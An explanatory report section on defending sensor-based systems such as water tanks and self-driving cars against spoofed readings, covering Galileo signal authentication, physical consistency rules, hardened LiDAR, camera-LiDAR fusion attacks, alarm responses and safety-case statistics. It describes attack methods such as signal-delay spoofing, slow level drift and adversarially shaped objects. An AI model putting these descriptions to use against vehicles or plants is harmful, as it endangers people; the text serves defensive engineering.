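A learned detector can flag a false reading, but it doesn't give a car another way to steer when its camera is unreliable, or keep a plant's tank from overflowing when a level reading is wrong. Other safeguards can make false readings harder to deliver, catch some attacks that the detector misses, or limit the damage when an attack raises no alarm. They add less protection if the attacks that evade the detector also evade them.

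### Authenticating a reading

On a plant's network, a sensor can attach a short tag to each reading. It calculates the tag from the reading and a secret key that it shares with the controller, so an intruder without the key can't produce a valid tag for a different value. The calculation should also include a counter or the time. Otherwise the intruder could record a reading of 800 mm and its tag, then resend both an hour later.

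As long as the key stays secret, this prevents an intruder on the network from changing or replaying readings. It doesn't help against forged echoes, or against an intruder who takes over the sensor or the controller, because both devices hold the key. An attacker can still block messages, so the controller needs instructions for what to do when readings stop arriving.

Satellite navigation can't rely on a shared secret, because anyone who extracted the key from one receiver could forge signals for all the others. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, publishes its keys instead, but only after using them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*, describe how its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) works:

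1. A satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data, with a tag calculated from the data, the time and a key that is still secret.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tag.
3. The satellite later broadcasts the key, and the receiver checks that it belongs to a series that Galileo has signed.
4. The receiver recalculates the tag. If the result matches the stored tag, the data are genuine.

An attacker learns the key too late to use it, provided the receiver knows the time. If the receiver's clock is several minutes slow, an attacker can forge a message with a key that Galileo has already published, and the receiver will accept it. According to *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025), a receiver therefore needs an outside time source accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds.

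OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, the EU has required all newly registered trucks and buses to have a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). In outdoor tests in Norway, receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from altered ones, according to the European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026).

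However, the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) allows OSNMA only for purposes that are not safety-critical, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it.

### Genuine messages, false distances

OSNMA authenticates the content of a satellite's messages but not their arrival time. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from each satellite, and one microsecond corresponds to 300 m. An attacker can therefore make the receiver calculate a wrong position by retransmitting genuine messages with a different delay for each satellite, and every tag will still be valid.

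Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to close this gap. A receiver times a signal by lining up the satellite's rapid code with its own copy. The codes of ordinary civil signals are public, so an attacker can generate them with any delay. SAS encrypts the code on one frequency. The receiver downloads fragments of the future code in encrypted form, records the signal when a fragment is due, and decrypts the fragment once OSNMA has published the key. If the fragment matches the recording at the expected delay, the distance measurement came from the encrypted signal.

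An attacker can't generate the encrypted code in advance, but could pick up the signal and relay it immediately. The code would still match, so the receiver would have to detect the attack from the extra delay.

Galileo began testing the encryption in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* calls this the first real-world positioning with SAS, but gives no error rates. Validation and accreditation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

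Neither service works in real time. An OSNMA key arrives about 30 seconds after the tags it verifies, and a car at 100 km/h covers more than 800 m in that time, so the car has to act on some measurements before it can check whether they were genuine.

A failed authentication check doesn't prove that someone has forged the signal, either. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) presents measurements that Islam, Hammarberg and colleagues took in eastern Estonia during real jamming. There was no spoofing, and their receiver never lost the satellites completely, but OSNMA still failed for some of them. A receiver that accepts only authenticated signals may therefore discard genuine ones just when it has few good signals left.

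### Physical rules and hardened sensors

A physical invariant can check a reading without any training data. In a tank with a base area A, for example, the level h should change according to

A Δh = (inflow − outflow) Δt.

Suppose the base is 2 m² and an attacker carries out the slow drift described earlier, at 0.05 mm per second. The flow meters then show 0.1 litres per second more water entering than leaving. If they are accurate to 0.01 litres per second, the rule exposes the attack.

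To stay within the meters' error, the attacker would have to slow the drift to 0.005 mm per second, or 18 mm an hour. Adding 200 mm would then take 11 hours instead of about one. An attacker who also controls a flow meter can avoid this delay by making all the readings agree. The attacker in Jia and colleagues' experiment got past SWaT's rules in a similar way.

Hardened sensors make the physical attack more difficult. Zhang and colleagues list timing checks, cryptographic encoding and the rejection of abnormal signals among the defences in newer LiDARs. Timing helps because a spoofer that waits for each laser pulse before replying can't make an object appear closer than the spoofer is. To do that, it has to predict when the next pulse will fire. If the LiDAR shifts its pulses randomly by up to a microsecond, a wrong prediction can misplace a false point by up to 150 m, and the points meant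 to form a fake car scatter.

These defences do little against the mirror attacks described earlier. They may also fail if an attacker bypasses the optics. Jin and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, used electromagnetic interference to alter LiDAR scans and switch the sensor off.

Some safeguards don't depend on sensor readings. An overflow pipe drains a tank at a fixed height whatever the level sensor reads, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is too high. An intruder on the network can't stop either from working by falsifying readings. These safeguards don't reveal an attack, but they limit the harm it can do. A low speed limit also reduces the harm a self-driving shuttle can do if its sensors are wrong.

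### Why independence matters

Suppose a learned detector and a rule checker each miss 10% of attacks, and an alarm from either one is enough. An attack succeeds only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(checker misses | detector misses).

Suppose a detector and a checker each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both (10% × 10%). If the checker misses half of the attacks that get past the detector, 5% get past both. If the same attacks defeat both, the figure is 10%, and the checker adds no protection. Testing the two safeguards separately can't show which case applies, so researchers have to run both on the same attacks and count how many neither one catches.

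Even a true average of 1% may be too optimistic, because attackers don't choose at random. An attacker who knows both safeguards will look for an attack in that 1% and use it every time.

Adding safeguards also affects false alarms. If two safeguards each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and either can raise an alarm, the combined rate is about 0.2%, or 170 false alarms a day at one decision per second. If their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would reduce this to about one every 12 days. But if each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the system would then miss 19% instead of 1%.

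Sensors of different types can still share a weakness. Software uses the car's estimated movement to correct each LiDAR scan, because the car moves while the laser sweeps around. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which a forged satellite position makes this correction distort the scan, so the attacker doesn't need a laser. Signals on different frequencies aren't necessarily independent either. In Estonia, the jamming affected satellite signals in all three bands that the researchers measured.

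### Fusion under attack

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest evidence that the two sensors share a weakness. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects a LiDAR scan, whereas a change of shape affects both the scan and the camera image. The researchers took computer models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how each would look to both sensors. They then adjusted its shape until the fusion software overlooked the object.

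| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Objects inserted into recorded road scenes | More than 91% success |
| Printed object in front of a real LiDAR | Undetected in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature scene with a real camera and LiDAR | 85–90% success at 20 positions |
| Altered cone in a driving simulator with Apollo | Collision in all 100 runs |
| Normal cone in the same simulator | No collisions |

The attackers knew the fusion software completely, but the same objects also worked against other fusion software about 75% of the time on average. Both sensors correctly measured a real object and the software misinterpreted the data, so this was not strictly a sensor attack, and authentication and hardened sensors would not have helped. The result still disproves the assumption that camera and LiDAR perception fail independently.

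An attack on one sensor can be enough to disrupt a system that combines several. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms that combine a camera with radar. It applied eight kinds of disturbance to the images, including blur and the distortion from an extra lens, and three kinds to the radar data, but never altered both at once. Even moderate disturbances of the images severely reduced performance with the radar data intact. Disturbing the radar data did less harm, especially to object detection.

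Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms' strong dependence on camera features. The radar made the combined estimate more accurate in normal conditions, but couldn't replace the camera. A model can also depend on LiDAR in this way. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, describes an attack that deceived a camera–LiDAR model by altering only the LiDAR data.

A system that fuses its sensors is therefore redundant only if it also produces a separate estimate from each one, so that it can compare the estimates before combining them and continue with one sensor if the other fails. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend estimating each sensor's reliability and checking whether the sensors agree.

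An attacker might try to make the camera and LiDAR agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching images and LiDAR points of a false car or pedestrian into 400 recorded scenes, and the perception software accepted the false object in 342 of them. This is weak evidence about real attacks because they inserted the data digitally, which assumes that both forgeries have already succeeded. On a real road, the attacker would have to project an image and inject laser points at the same apparent spot, within tens of milliseconds of each other, while the target car was moving.

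### After the alarm

After an alarm, the system has to decide which readings to stop using. If it has three level sensors, it can exclude the one that disagrees, provided the other two haven't been compromised. If it has only a level sensor and a pressure gauge, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and excluding the uncompromised one would leave the system relying on a reading the attacker controls.

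The system can then estimate the missing value from other sensors. In the tank example, it can use the flow meters to estimate the level for a while. With a combined flow error of 0.01 litres per second, the estimate drifts by up to 18 mm an hour, so a tank with 150 mm to spare is safe for about eight hours, which is plenty of time for someone to measure the level with a dipstick.

A car that rejects the satellite position can rely on its motion sensors alone for only a few seconds. If they have a constant sideways acceleration error of 0.05 m/s², the position estimate is off by half a metre after 4.5 seconds. Braking from 100 km/h at a moderate 4 m/s² takes about seven seconds, by which time the error is 1.2 m. To stop within its lane, the car also needs a camera that can see the lane markings, or another source that the attacker hasn't affected.

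If an attacker has been shifting the car's estimated position for ten seconds before the alarm, the estimate will still be wrong after the software excludes the GPS. The software should therefore store earlier states, return to one from before the suspected attack, and recalculate the movement since then from the trusted sensors. The stored states must go back to before the attack began, so a record of the last minute would not help against a drift that began an hour ago.

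A car without a reliable estimate can slow down or stop. This worked fairly well in the model-car test by Burruss and colleagues, where the car that could reject images left the track in only 2 of 12 runs. But the car drove very slowly, on a track without other traffic.

Full-size cars have emergency brakes as a backup, but these are unreliable too. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular car models failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. Many such brakes use radar, which attackers can also spoof. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its crew needs another way to navigate, and a drone needs a reliable estimate of its movement even to land.

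Calling an operator works best in a slow process such as filling a tank. The operator needs to know which readings disagree and how much time is left, because they can't tell from an alarm that shows only "anomaly" whether to close a valve or repair a sensor.

### When the response does the damage

A needless emergency stop can cause a collision. Cao and colleagues point out that even a car that brakes in time can't prevent the vehicle behind from hitting it. Whether to brake depends on the probability p that the alarm is real, the harm H from ignoring a real attack, and the harm B from braking for no reason. If braking would prevent the attack's damage, it does less expected harm than ignoring the alarm when

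p > B / (H + B).

Suppose ignoring an attack is 20 times as harmful as a needless emergency stop. Braking hard then makes sense only if p, the probability that the alarm is correct, is above 4.8%. In the earlier example with one attack a year, only 1.5% of alarms were correct, so the car should not brake hard on such an alarm alone. If slowing down gently would also prevent the damage, and did only a tenth as much harm as braking hard when the alarm was false, it would make sense whenever p was above 0.5%. The car could slow down first and brake hard only if another sensor confirmed the danger.

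An attacker can also deliberately set off the car's response to a detected attack. To make a car brake for a ghost vehicle, the attacker has to produce a convincing object over many LiDAR scans. If the car also brakes whenever its detector finds an inconsistent object, the detector may make the attack easier, because a few badly placed points could be enough.

Requiring confirmation from a second sensor makes it harder for an attacker to cause an alarm, but delays the response to a real attack. Designers therefore have to test the detector and the response together, against attackers who want to cause an alarm as well as those who want to avoid one.

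### What 300 successful trials prove

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular use. A learned detector can contribute to a safety case, but its test results support only a limited claim.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm in time in all 300 independent trials. If its true miss rate were m, the probability of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

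m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

| Trials | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Even a detector that caught all 36 SWaT attacks could only support a claim that it misses no more than 8% of attacks. Repeating one attack 300 times wouldn't help much, because we would learn little about how well the detector catches other attacks.

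The limit applies only to attacks like those in the trials. Cao and colleagues' simulated car never hit a normal cone. A hundred such runs would put an upper limit of 3% on the collision rate for normal cones, but the car hit the altered cone every time. The trials should include adaptive attacks, although no sample can represent methods that nobody has invented yet. Retraining the detector also weakens the evidence, because the trials tested the old version.

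False alarms are easier to measure because normal operation provides plenty of data. If a detector runs for 3,000 hours without a false alarm, and false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the rate is at most about one per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. This limit doesn't apply to seasons or operating modes absent from those hours.

A safety case is stronger if it doesn't depend on the detector alone having a tiny miss rate. Suppose the detector misses at most 1% of the expected attacks, and an overflow pipe is blocked 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, at most 1 in 10,000 of those attacks leads to a flood. The safety case then depends on regular inspections of the pipe as well as on the detector, and it needs evidence that an attacker can't block the pipe.

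### What standards and regulators ask for

UN Regulation 155, which covers the approval of new vehicle types in the EU and many other countries, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and take measures to detect and prevent attacks. Its annex lists forged satellite navigation messages as a threat and verifying the authenticity and integrity of messages as a countermeasure.

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, sets out how manufacturers should analyse threats, rate the risks and test their countermeasures. It doesn't prescribe particular technologies, so the manufacturer has to justify the choice of a learned detector, a physical rule or both.

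Two other documents cover safety rather than security. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misinterprets a scene in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so following it is not enough to address sensor attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that errors of the AI system don't create an unreasonable risk.

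EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation offers guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under this guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a model may operate and monitor whether its inputs stay within them. This monitoring would still accept a spoofed position on a normal route.
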